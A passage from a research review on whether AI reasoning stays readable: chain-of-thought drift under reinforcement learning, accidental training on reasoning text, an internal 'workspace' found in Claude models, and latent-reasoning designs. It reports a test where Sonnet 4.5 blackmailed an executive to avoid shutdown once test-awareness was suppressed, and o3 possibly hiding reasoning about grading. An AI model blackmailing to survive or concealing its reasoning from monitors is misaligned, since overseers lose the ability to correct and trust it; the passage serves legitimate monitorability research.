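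Under their third theorem, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that keeping reasoning monitorable may be impossible without losing performance. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion very well, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that writes the same reasoning as people but is right 99.9% of the time has drifted by 0.37, in units of natural logarithms. At 99.9999%, it has drifted by 1.06. Drift grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

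Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model repeats people's wrong reasoning on a hard problem and then gives the right answer, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English. That would count as drift because people rarely produce such reasoning, but anyone could still read it.

The experiment is more useful. They trained three small base models on school mathematics with each method, using five random seeds per method. To measure readability, they adapted Roytburg and colleagues' test. Three other small models read part of each chain of thought and guessed the answer it was heading for, this time without seeing the question. They also had models read text from sibling runs that differed only in the seed. Negative numbers mean that text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from supervised training:

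| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Right after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Right after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Readability to sibling runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The base models kept writing new questions after answering, so in the figures from before training, a question counts as right if either the first or the last answer was correct. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow. In one example, Llama confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog.

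Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If so, it will be worst on the problems where models have the most to learn. All the models wrote under the same 256-token cap, so a narrower channel can't explain the difference. The results for sibling runs also fit drift better than human shorthand, since runs that copied the same human habits should have been able to read one another's text.

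But three models are too few to establish the pattern, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its skill at arithmetic. The supervised models had learned from clear worked solutions, which gave them an advantage in readability unrelated to drift. A model that leaves its key step until late in the text would also score badly, even if it wrote perfect English. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so the weaker results of reinforcement learning on Llama and Gemma don't explain it.

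### R1-Zero and surviving gibberish

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. It is the best-known public case of this approach. The model reasoned well, but DeepSeek reported "poor readability and language mixing", especially between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company added supervised examples and a reward for keeping to one language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance somewhat.

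Schoen takes R1-Zero as evidence of what happens by default, and Sullivan and Koller see the drop in performance from discouraging mixed languages as support for their third theorem. But human shorthand would also explain the drop. If the most useful reasoning the model learned in pretraining came from bilingual notes, forbidding that style would hurt performance even if the model had invented nothing. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether mixed languages count as drift, because bilingual people mix languages all the time. Nostalgebraist also remembers R1-Zero's reasoning as much more readable than o3's.

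Real gibberish can also survive reinforcement learning. Meta says in its report on CWM, an open model for research on code, that gibberish usually earns less reward and declines early in training. It can increase later if some attempts containing it succeed and training reinforces them. Meta saw this especially when the model worked as an agent on software tasks. A commenter in the debate over 1a3orn's findings says it is easy to set up training badly enough that agents write gibberish and still do their task, but suspects that this damages their other abilities.

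*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would work better. A model that went straight into reinforcement learning became incoherent partway through training, then stopped reasoning but still earned rewards for the format of its replies. Models that had first learned from examples of reasoning kept writing coherent text during the same reinforcement learning. Their accuracy rose too, from 38% to about 71% for the models given real examples.

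*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that rewarding answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning affects them. Supervised training on between 2 and 512 examples could strengthen that effect.

Whether training repairs bad reasoning seems to depend on whether the fault interferes with the answer. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning worked about as well after a model had imitated incorrect reasoning as after correct reasoning, but became extremely ineffective when the examples paired questions with reasoning that belonged to other questions. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which used errors that models had made, also found that later reinforcement learning could repair the damage. In *Beyond Semantics*, small transformers trained from scratch on corrupted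 reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised their accuracy without making the reasoning any more valid.

### Who has trained the reasoning text?

Developers have often influenced their models' reasoning, sometimes without knowing it, so a model with readable reasoning is not necessarily good evidence against the idea that reasoning drifts by default.

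Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects what Anthropic has disclosed:

- For Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic traced the error to computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
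- An earlier error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.
- Opus 4's reasoning was also visible to the reward, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided clearly whether to avoid this.

OpenAI has had similar accidents. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

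Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that training on Claude's replies affects the style of its reasoning more than these accidents do, because the model doesn't distinguish sharply between replies and reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training on replies can change the reasoning, even if the grader never sees it. A model that learns to write safe-looking replies may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. And since each token depends on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking reply more likely, in which case rewarding the reply also reinforces the reasoning.

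A model can also pick up its style of reasoning from an earlier model. Nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic reported deliberately rewarding the reasoning text of its earlier models and stopping with Claude 4.5. According to Nostalgebraist, the newer models still learned from the older ones' chains of thought before reinforcement learning. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI's GPT-5 models inherited o3's vocabulary in the same way. If so, the strange words in GPT-5's reasoning aren't separate evidence that reinforcement learning produces such words.

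Training on the text may also improve its appearance without making it more informative. In one test, the share of o3's samples that contained reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% at release, and the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model stopped thinking about being graded or stopped writing about it.

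### Can readable models count against drift?

Nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's view, as argued, is compatible with any observation. Schoen can treat unreadable reasoning as what happens by default and attribute readable reasoning to steps the developer took, or might have taken. For example, Schoen first cited R1's gibberish as evidence of drift. When nostalgebraist replied that R1 is usually readable, Schoen pointed to the steps DeepSeek had taken to make it so.

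This is a fair objection to using released models as evidence, and it applies to both sides. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that reasoning stays readable during reinforcement learning if it starts out readable. On that account, Claude's reasoning stayed readable after Anthropic stopped rewarding it because Claude had learned from readable chains of thought. The 8% error, discovered later, makes Claude a much weaker example. Supporters of Nostalgebraist's explanation could also account for any unreadable model by saying that its reasoning was hard to read from the start.

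Nostalgebraist has a stronger point about o3. Safety training was the one intervention on reasoning text whose effect on style OpenAI could compare before and after, and it seems to have made the text less readable, which surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist. This makes it hard to assume that unknown interventions at every other company made reasoning more readable. Schoen replies that supervised training on safety policies and rewards for pleasant-looking reasoning are different kinds of pressure and could easily have different effects.

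Nostalgebraist and Schoen agree that o3's repetitive loops are probably useless, and that developers could have readable reasoning without giving up much performance. Nostalgebraist thinks that current levels of training don't determine whether reasoning is readable, so it depends on details such as the starting point. Schoen thinks those details lead to drift unless someone prevents it. The evidence from o3 shows that drift happens in at least one leading model, but it can't show how common drift would be in others.

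### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out, researchers would need to train many copies of one base model on the same problems, using a program to check the answers so that no grader reads the text. They would vary three things independently: the length penalty, any reward for readable reasoning, and the examples the model imitates first, which could be careful prose, hurried notes or nothing. Each combination would need several random seeds. Redwood Research suggests testing whether the reasoning affects the reward by altering only the reasoning in a finished attempt and scoring it again.

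If the odd text is an efficient code, it should appear mainly under the length penalty and work better than plain English at the same number of tokens. If it is drift, it should appear without a length penalty, differ between seeds, and grow when the problems are new to the model. If it is human shorthand, it should follow the examples and look similar across seeds. Training a small model from scratch on data without hurried notes would test the shorthand explanation more directly, because the shorthand should then disappear. Leftover text should be easy to delete without hurting accuracy, once the model has adapted to the edited text.

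Translating the odd text into plain English would help to distinguish compression from drift. If the translation works just as well but needs many more tokens, the original was compressed. If it works as well at about the same length, the words had only changed their meanings.

Sullivan and Koller have done part of this, using several seeds and problems that varied in novelty, and their code is public. They didn't vary the length penalty or the style of the starting examples. Varying both would take fairly little compute with one-billion-parameter models. But text from models that small never became as hard to read as o3's, so finding no new code at that size wouldn't rule one out in larger models.

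## Do networks form a narrow, readable interface inside themselves?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers imposed the narrow channel, so the results give little evidence about whether training leads networks to form one when they aren't forced to. A single pass through a model is a better test, because the model can move thousands of numbers from layer to layer and there is no obvious pressure to use fewer.

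Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in neuroscience in 1988, suggests what to look for. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes, such as those for vision and movement, that run in parallel and mostly separately. They share a small workspace that only a little information can enter at once, and whatever enters becomes available to all of them. The theory is about consciousness, but researchers can study the mechanism it proposes, a narrow channel between cooperating parts, by itself.

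In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that neural networks use an attention mechanism to pick a few elements from a large internal state and pass them on to later processing. He compared this small state to a sentence, which mentions only a few things but can still be very likely true. For example, "The glass will break if it falls" leaves out nearly everything else in the room. A network that had to work with such small pieces should learn concepts close to those of language. This is an early version of the hypothesis, though Bengio offered it as theory.

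Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that something like a workspace forms in Anthropic's Claude models, although nobody designed them to have one. Most of their results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation list makes the model more likely to write, now or later:

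1. Take the activation list at one layer and one token position. Work out how a tiny change to each number would alter the top layer's list, at that position and at every later one. The result is a table of slopes called a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 short texts, to get one table for each layer.
3. To read a new activation list, multiply it by the table for its layer. This estimates what the list would contribute at the top of the stack.
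4. Turn that estimate into a score for every token, using the model's own final step, and rank the tokens.

In symbols, the table for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h is a list of activations, t is the position where the change happens, t′ is the position where its effect appears, and E is the average.

Because the lens averages effects across texts, it picks out patterns that generally make the model more likely to produce a word. Suppose that raising one number in the list raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, while raising a second number raises it by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens keeps the first effect and drops the second.

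Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranks 21 first at one depth, 42 first slightly later, and 49 first only in the final layers.

### A small part of the activations

The lens gives each token its own direction in the space of activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activation vectors you can make by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Each activation vector the network produces then has a part inside the J-space and a part outside it.

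The researchers measured how much of the J-space a model uses at once by rebuilding its activations from J-space directions, adding one at a time until another helped no more than a random direction would. This took about 25 directions in the middle layers and almost none in the first third of the model. Those directions explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than random directions did.

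Specifying which 25 of 100,000 directions are active takes about 330 bits, not counting how strongly each one is active. That is about 20 times what a single token can carry, but far less than the 131,072 bits that one activation list can nominally hold.

### Editing the words

The researchers tested whether the lens's words affect the model's answers or are only a by-product. They replaced one word's direction with another's and left the rest of the activation alone. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

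One edit could also change the answers to several kinds of question. When "China" replaced "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But such swaps worked much less well outside geography. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the number swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't align with their tokens.

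These swaps used directions that the lens had chosen. For a fairer comparison, Gurnee and colleagues also measured concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over suitable prompts. They then split each concept into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately:

| What they swapped | New concept among the top five when the model names its choice | New answer to a two-step question |
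|---|---|---|
| The lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in the first test and roughly 10% to 15% in the second. A small, word-like part of each concept therefore produced most of that concept's effect on the model's reports and reasoning.

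A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then named the language as French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so someone reading the lens could easily conclude that the word affected the continuation when it didn't.

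By contrast, no numbers appeared in the lens while a model broke lines at a fixed width, even though the task requires keeping track of each line's length. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the length, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65.

The most striking edit for oversight was in a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading, and the model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. With those words and similar ones removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. The share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%.

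Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is cautious about this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Removing the direction for a word may only stop the model from writing that word, which could by itself change what the model does next.

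### Removing the words altogether

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, but kept the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to write next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The model did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage.

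The model also stayed fluent. At most positions in ordinary text, its predictions changed much less than its answers to two-step questions did. Where they did change, the model tended to give a plausible but generic continuation, as if information about the passage's topic were missing. Sparing the most likely next tokens must have helped keep the model fluent, but they were spared in the reasoning tests too.

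In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues disabled some of the model's attention heads, the units that copy information from one position to another. They chose the 1% of heads in the middle layers that were best at carrying J-space content. On ordinary text, the model's first choice of next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. But the rate at which the model could name a concept they had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%.

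Removing the lens directions hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out a chain of thought than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers think writing lets the model write down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, written reasoning and these internal words are partly interchangeable. Because larger models can do more in a single pass, Nanda sees tools for reading a model's working memory as a backup for monitoring its chain of thought.

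### How much of the readability comes from the lens?

Every direction in the lens has a token as its label, so the lens can only produce words and parts of words. It would list the nearest tokens even if a model reasoned in completely alien concepts. The lens producing words is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis.

The instrument doesn't guarantee that the words will fit the task or that editing them will have the effect their meanings predict. Replacing the "spider" direction with "ant" produced the right number of legs for an ant, which would not have happened if later layers had used the "spider" direction for something unrelated to spiders. This makes the swaps much better evidence of shared meaning than the lists of words.

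A swap could also succeed by changing the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this in Sonnet 4.5 by comparing the layers at which each kind of edit worked. Edits to the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than edits to the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept first.

This result held up less well in a different model. Nanda and two junior researchers built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Tests involving other languages and misspelled words worked. But on two-step questions, swapping the answer consistently worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the less interesting explanation may apply there. Tests of arithmetic and planned rhymes failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model is weaker. Nanda is still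 persuaded that models keep a working memory of this kind. But the hypothesis covers networks from many developers, and one mixed replication is not much evidence for it.

The lens shows only fragments of a concept that has no token of its own, such as "black" for "blackmail". Some of the lists it produces make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens.

To recover longer phrases, Gurnee and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in ten short phrases and another to turn each phrase back into a direction. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a statistical adjustment. The method resembles a natural language autoencoder, but the second model stays fixed while the first one learns, so it can't adapt to false descriptions. They suspect that this makes the phrases less likely to be made up.

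The way the lens selects directions may also explain some of the evidence for broadcasting. In the middle layers, feed-forward steps amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to lens directions as to ordinary ones. Butlin and colleagues, four researchers on AI consciousness who wrote another of the invited responses, point out that the lens selects directions that have large effects on later text. Such directions would probably have wide influence even if each one worked through a separate mechanism and they shared no workspace.

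One experiment partly avoids this problem by measuring the activations without the lens. The researchers fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way up, they were usually close to those for one country or the other. Meaningful words begin to appear in the lens at about the same depth. The format of the activations seems to change there, but the experiment doesn't show that the new format consists of words.

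### Why would a network use words internally?

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's internal results take a form close to tokens because the model can act only by writing tokens, which makes that form convenient. Nanda's explanation starts from the need for a stable format. Suppose a model reads the name Michael Jordan and retrieves "basketball" before the text shows whether sport is relevant. Many later computations may need that fact, so it has to be in the same direction for all of them. Any direction would do, but in some contexts the model will have to write the word "basketball". Training on many texts keeps reinforcing the direction that leads to that word, while the arbitrary alternatives cancel out.

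This would also explain how a network can form a readable interface despite the relabelling argument. Two layers could use any shared symbol for basketball, but the final step has to turn one direction into the actual word, and human text determines when that word is correct.

In both explanations, the readable labels come from the vocabulary the model must write in, not from the narrowness of the channel. The base model has a J-space before it is trained as an assistant, so learning to predict text seems to be enough to produce one. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that can generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. By the same reasoning, a network that outputs only protein sequences might have an internal interface made of amino acids, which few people could read.

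### Does anything force the interface to be narrow?

The J-space is small partly because the researchers limit how many directions can combine, and they call their choice of limit "somewhat arbitrary". The comparison with random directions independently supports the figure of 25, but this figure is a count of tokens, and several tokens can describe one idea.

One experiment used lists of 80 words to count the ideas present in the model at once. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had already read were present at any moment across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the model had read the first few words, including words it had not yet reached. Many active directions can therefore represent a single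 idea, such as "animals".

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, make a similar point in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They note that 25 is far above the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. They think overlap between tokens inflates the figure, and that the contents may be best understood as a single state of mind. Butlin and colleagues worry that the count is too low because it leaves out any concept that has no token. Both problems could be present, so the true capacity is still uncertain.

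The best evidence of a real limit comes from giving the model two silent tasks while it copied a sentence. The model seems to hold two ideas easily, but a calculation crowds out other content. When the tasks were to think about citrus fruits and farm animals, the two subjects shared token positions 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected by chance. When the tasks were to think about fruit and do a sum, they shared positions only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. The answer to the sum appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only task.

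The J-space's limited capacity does not show that the network is under pressure to use a narrow channel. More than 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, and the model uses this wider channel for much of its work, so the J-space is a bottleneck only for some kinds of reasoning. It may also hold few ideas at a time simply because a sentence about spiders doesn't call for more. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know what determines which information enters. Training otherwise similar models with longer activation lists would help to show whether a lack of room is a factor.

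### Interfaces that designers impose

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) forces a network's internal channels to be narrow. The method replaces a list of activations with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned codebook, so later layers receive only the chosen codes. For example, choosing eight codes from 10,000 conveys about 91 bits.

Language models with up to 410 million parameters still worked under this restriction, with a modest loss of performance. Many of the codes matched recognisable ideas, such as months of the year or negative emotions, and switching on a code could steer the text toward that code's topic. In a simpler test, a network learned sequences from an artificial system with far more states than the network had neurons, and the network gave different states their own codes.

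This is good evidence that a narrow internal channel can produce messages with distinct, meaningful parts. But each code is an entry number in the codebook, and the researchers had to work out its meaning from the texts that activated it. Even though the networks had learned from human text, their codes had to be interpreted, much like the symbols in signalling games.

Later designs have built in a shared workspace more directly. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2025 design by Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, and contrast such designs with the J-space, which emerged without anyone designing it. Codebook features have the imposed limit that the J-space lacks, but they don't come with its word labels. Researchers could combine the two methods to test Bengio's idea more directly, by shrinking a model's codebook in stages and checking whether its codes move closer to the lens directions for words.

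## Will AI models keep a narrow channel when a wider one is possible?

A chain of thought is narrow because developers built transformers to feed back one token at a time. The hypothesis's first claim is that training pushes networks toward narrow channels. If that is true, models should stay close to text even when developers give them a practical way to pass activations from step to step. Several such methods now exist, and early results suggest that networks use the extra width when they have it. The strongest reasons to keep text are the supply of human writing and the cost of training.

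### The case for widening

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also gives an economic reason to widen the channel. AI companies used to spend about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining as on later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two had become roughly equal. Widening the channel by passing activations between steps makes pretraining much slower, but it slows reinforcement learning only a little, because the model already has to write its tokens one after another. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computing power, a wider channel slows training less overall.

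The full-bandwidth transformer shows what a company might gain. It combines the last token with the activation list that produced it:

input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

Here h is the previous top activation list, e is the list of numbers for the token, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry of W₁h reaches the next step. If the first two entries of W₁h are 2.0 and −1.0, and the token's multipliers for them are 0.9 and 0.1, the next step receives 1.8 and −0.1.

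This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to produce a token. Wang and colleagues trained versions with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and these models roughly matched ordinary transformers trained on 1.5 times as much text. They also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved from words into the activations.

Wang and colleagues worried that a network might ignore the activations, especially if it had begun as an ordinary transformer, so they chose a formula that makes this difficult. They then tried a simple sum of the two lists, which would have let the network ignore the activations easily, and found no sign that it did. This is almost a direct test of the first claim, and the result is evidence against a general pressure toward narrow channels, though only from small-scale tests on small networks.

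*Attention Latent Feedback*, a follow-up from November 2026, widens the channel further by giving each step access to the outputs of individual parts of the previous step's layers, as well as the final activation list.

### Small errors and discrete symbols

The best argument for narrow channels based on the channel itself is that discrete symbols stop small errors from building up. Suppose a chain of 100 steps has to pass along the number 3, and each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each step passes on its value without rounding, the total error after n steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √n. After 100 steps that is 1.0, and the result is closer to another whole number than to 3 about 62% of the time.

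Now suppose each step rounds its result to the nearest whole number before passing it on. An error survives only if a single step is off by more than 0.5, or five standard deviations. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 steps is about one in 17,000.

Sampling a token is a kind of rounding. It removes small deviations, and when it goes wrong it leaves a definite wrong word, which the model can notice and correct later. But rounding helps only if the errors are small compared with the gaps between symbols:

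| Standard deviation of the error at each step | After 100 steps, without rounding | After 100 steps, with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | Almost always no error |
| 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

In the second row, about 20% of steps round to the wrong number, and the chain ends up slightly worse than it would without rounding.

A network can also correct errors in a continuous channel if it learns to pull its state back toward the correct value. If each step in the first example halved the error it received before adding its own, the error's standard deviation would settle at about 0.12, no matter how long the chain ran.

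Wang and colleagues found that feedback could be stable or unstable, depending on how they trained the network. They ran a whole text through it several times, with each pass using the activations from the previous pass, shifted along by one token. When they trained with only one or two passes, the activations became unstable once the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. When 3% of the training batches had three passes, the feedback stayed stable for 30 rounds, and a further test found similar stability over 1,000. So errors do accumulate, but training can fix this with fairly little extra computation. However, the network also received the correct token at every position, which may have corrected some of the errors, and stable activations can still be wrong.

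Even where the argument holds, it supports discrete messages more than narrow ones. Rounding each number in a list of 8,192 to one of 16 levels could also correct errors, and the list would hold up to 32,768 bits, about 2,000 times as much as a token.

### Reasons to keep human text

Ordinary pretraining is fast because the text already exists. To predict the tenth word of a sentence, the network needs the first nine, which are all in the data, so it can work on every position at the same time. If the tenth step also needs the ninth step's final activations, it can't start until the ninth step finishes.

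The repeated passes get around this, but they take more computing power. In the stability experiment, 75% of batches had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three. The average was 1.28 passes, so training would take roughly 28% more computing power than with single passes. If the main runs used a similar mix, they needed less extra computing power than training on 50% more text would. The wider channel therefore seems to be worth the extra computing power at this size, but nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model.

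Human text also gives models a huge supply of worked examples. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that networks have no comparable collection of reasoning in activations to learn from. A company could retrain a finished language model to reason without words, but the benefit might not justify the retraining. The model would still have to write emails and code, so it would need concepts that translate easily into language. Readable reasoning is also commercially useful, because customers can find out why a model misunderstood them and developers can detect misuse.

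A narrow channel that carried an invented code would have only some of these advantages:

| Reason to stay narrow | Would it also favour an invented code? |
|---|---|
| Discrete symbols remove small errors | Yes |
| The next step has less to sort through | Yes |
| Training can process a whole text at once | No, because the code isn't in the text |
| Human writing supplies examples | No |
| Customers and developers can read the reasoning | No |

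The advantages of a narrow channel give developers no reason to prefer English to a private code. Their reasons to prefer English are that existing data is written in it and that people want to read the result. So the forces that keep today's channel narrow are largely different from those that keep it readable.

### How Coconut reasons without words

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, is the best-known attempt to replace written reasoning with activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the central loop as

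eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the list of activations from the model's top layer, or "latent thought", and eₜ₊₁ is the model's next input. In Coconut, g leaves hₜ unchanged, so the model feeds the list directly into its bottom layer without replacing it with a token.

The model needs training to reason in latent thoughts. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes the process. Training starts with problems and written solutions. At each stage, the developers replace one more written step with a latent thought, until none are left. When the trained model is used, a special token starts the latent reasoning, the model runs for a fixed number of steps, and another special token makes it answer in words.

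A later method, CODI, jointly trains a model to reason in text and in activations. It pushes the two kinds of reasoning toward the same activations at a key token, and passes each latent thought through a small extra network before feeding it back into the model.

According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Coconut originally got 34% of elementary maths problems right, compared with 43% for written reasoning, using about a third as many tokens. Hao suspected it would have done better if it had learned to reason this way from the start. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested both methods on two small models, with six latent thoughts per problem. They trained every version in this table themselves except CODI on GPT-2 Small, for which they used a published copy:

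| Maths problems | GPT-2 Small, correct | Tokens | Llama-3.2-1B, correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8% | 3.2 | 30.1% | 4.2 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6% | 31.0 | 59.4% | 29.7 |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 9.2 | 35.7% | 10.2 |
| CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 56.0% | 13.2 |

An earlier paper reported 45.3% for Coconut with Llama. CODI nearly matches written reasoning with less than half the tokens, so latent reasoning can make these models more efficient, but it doesn't yet make them better at maths.

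Coconut's stronger results on logic puzzles about which categories things belong to probably came from extra training rather than from its latent thoughts. On one set of puzzles, it raised GPT-2's accuracy from 74.2% with written reasoning to 98.0%, and earlier researchers thought the model was using the wide channel to explore many paths at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it almost always gave the same answers without latent thoughts. When they trained a single model to answer in every mode, so that each mode had learned from the same data, it was exactly as accurate answering immediately as it was using Coconut's latent thoughts.

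### Decoding the hidden steps

Latent thoughts in these models are easier to read than one might expect. For each thought, Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten closest tokens in the model's vocabulary. In one problem, the model had to work out how long someone spent on three ten-minute crosswords and eight five-minute sudokus. The top tokens for successive thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

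They then searched automatically for complete solutions. On maths problems that the models got right, they found a standard solution in the latent thoughts at most 65% to 93% of the time. Some of these matches could be luck, because the search checked ten tokens per thought and the problems had a median of five acceptable solutions. A second method, which didn't need the solution beforehand, proposed a step, changed the numbers in the problem, and checked whether the latent thoughts changed as that step predicted. It produced a verified solution for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a problem for oversight, because people most need to read the reasoning when something has gone wrong.

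Two other papers support the same conclusion but define success differently. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can reconstruct written reasoning steps from latent thoughts with high fidelity. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires every intermediate result to appear in the right order. Its method, which uses a dedicated decoder to turn thoughts into text, passed on about half of the questions, more than any rival. When the researchers changed an intermediate value in a problem, the decoded text usually showed the new value, and the answer changed accordingly far more often than with rival methods.

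*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces continuous thoughts with discrete ones from a learned codebook. Its decoder recovers the correct mathematical steps in the published examples but sometimes changes details, such as writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper treats these mistakes as trivial. They matter more if someone relies on the decoder to monitor a model, because natural language autoencoders have produced fluent decoded text with many false details.

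A wide channel can be readable. But Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and the discrete method built its codebook from pictures of written reasoning. Their hidden steps may resemble human ones for that reason, much as ordinary chains of thought do. A model also has little opportunity to develop its own methods when it uses only six latent thoughts on a school maths problem. Long reinforcement learning could change latent thoughts as it changed o3's vocabulary, and readers would have no familiar words to help them notice.

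### How much reasoning could a design keep out of the text?

Opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation with no interpretable point along the way, puts a number on the risk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models ran from 4,490 to 11,662 steps, also worked out how it grows in other designs. Below, L is the number of layers, D the length of the activation list, T the number of tokens in view and C the number of latent thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors:

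| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Coconut, if nobody can read its latent thoughts | L × C × (log T + log D) |
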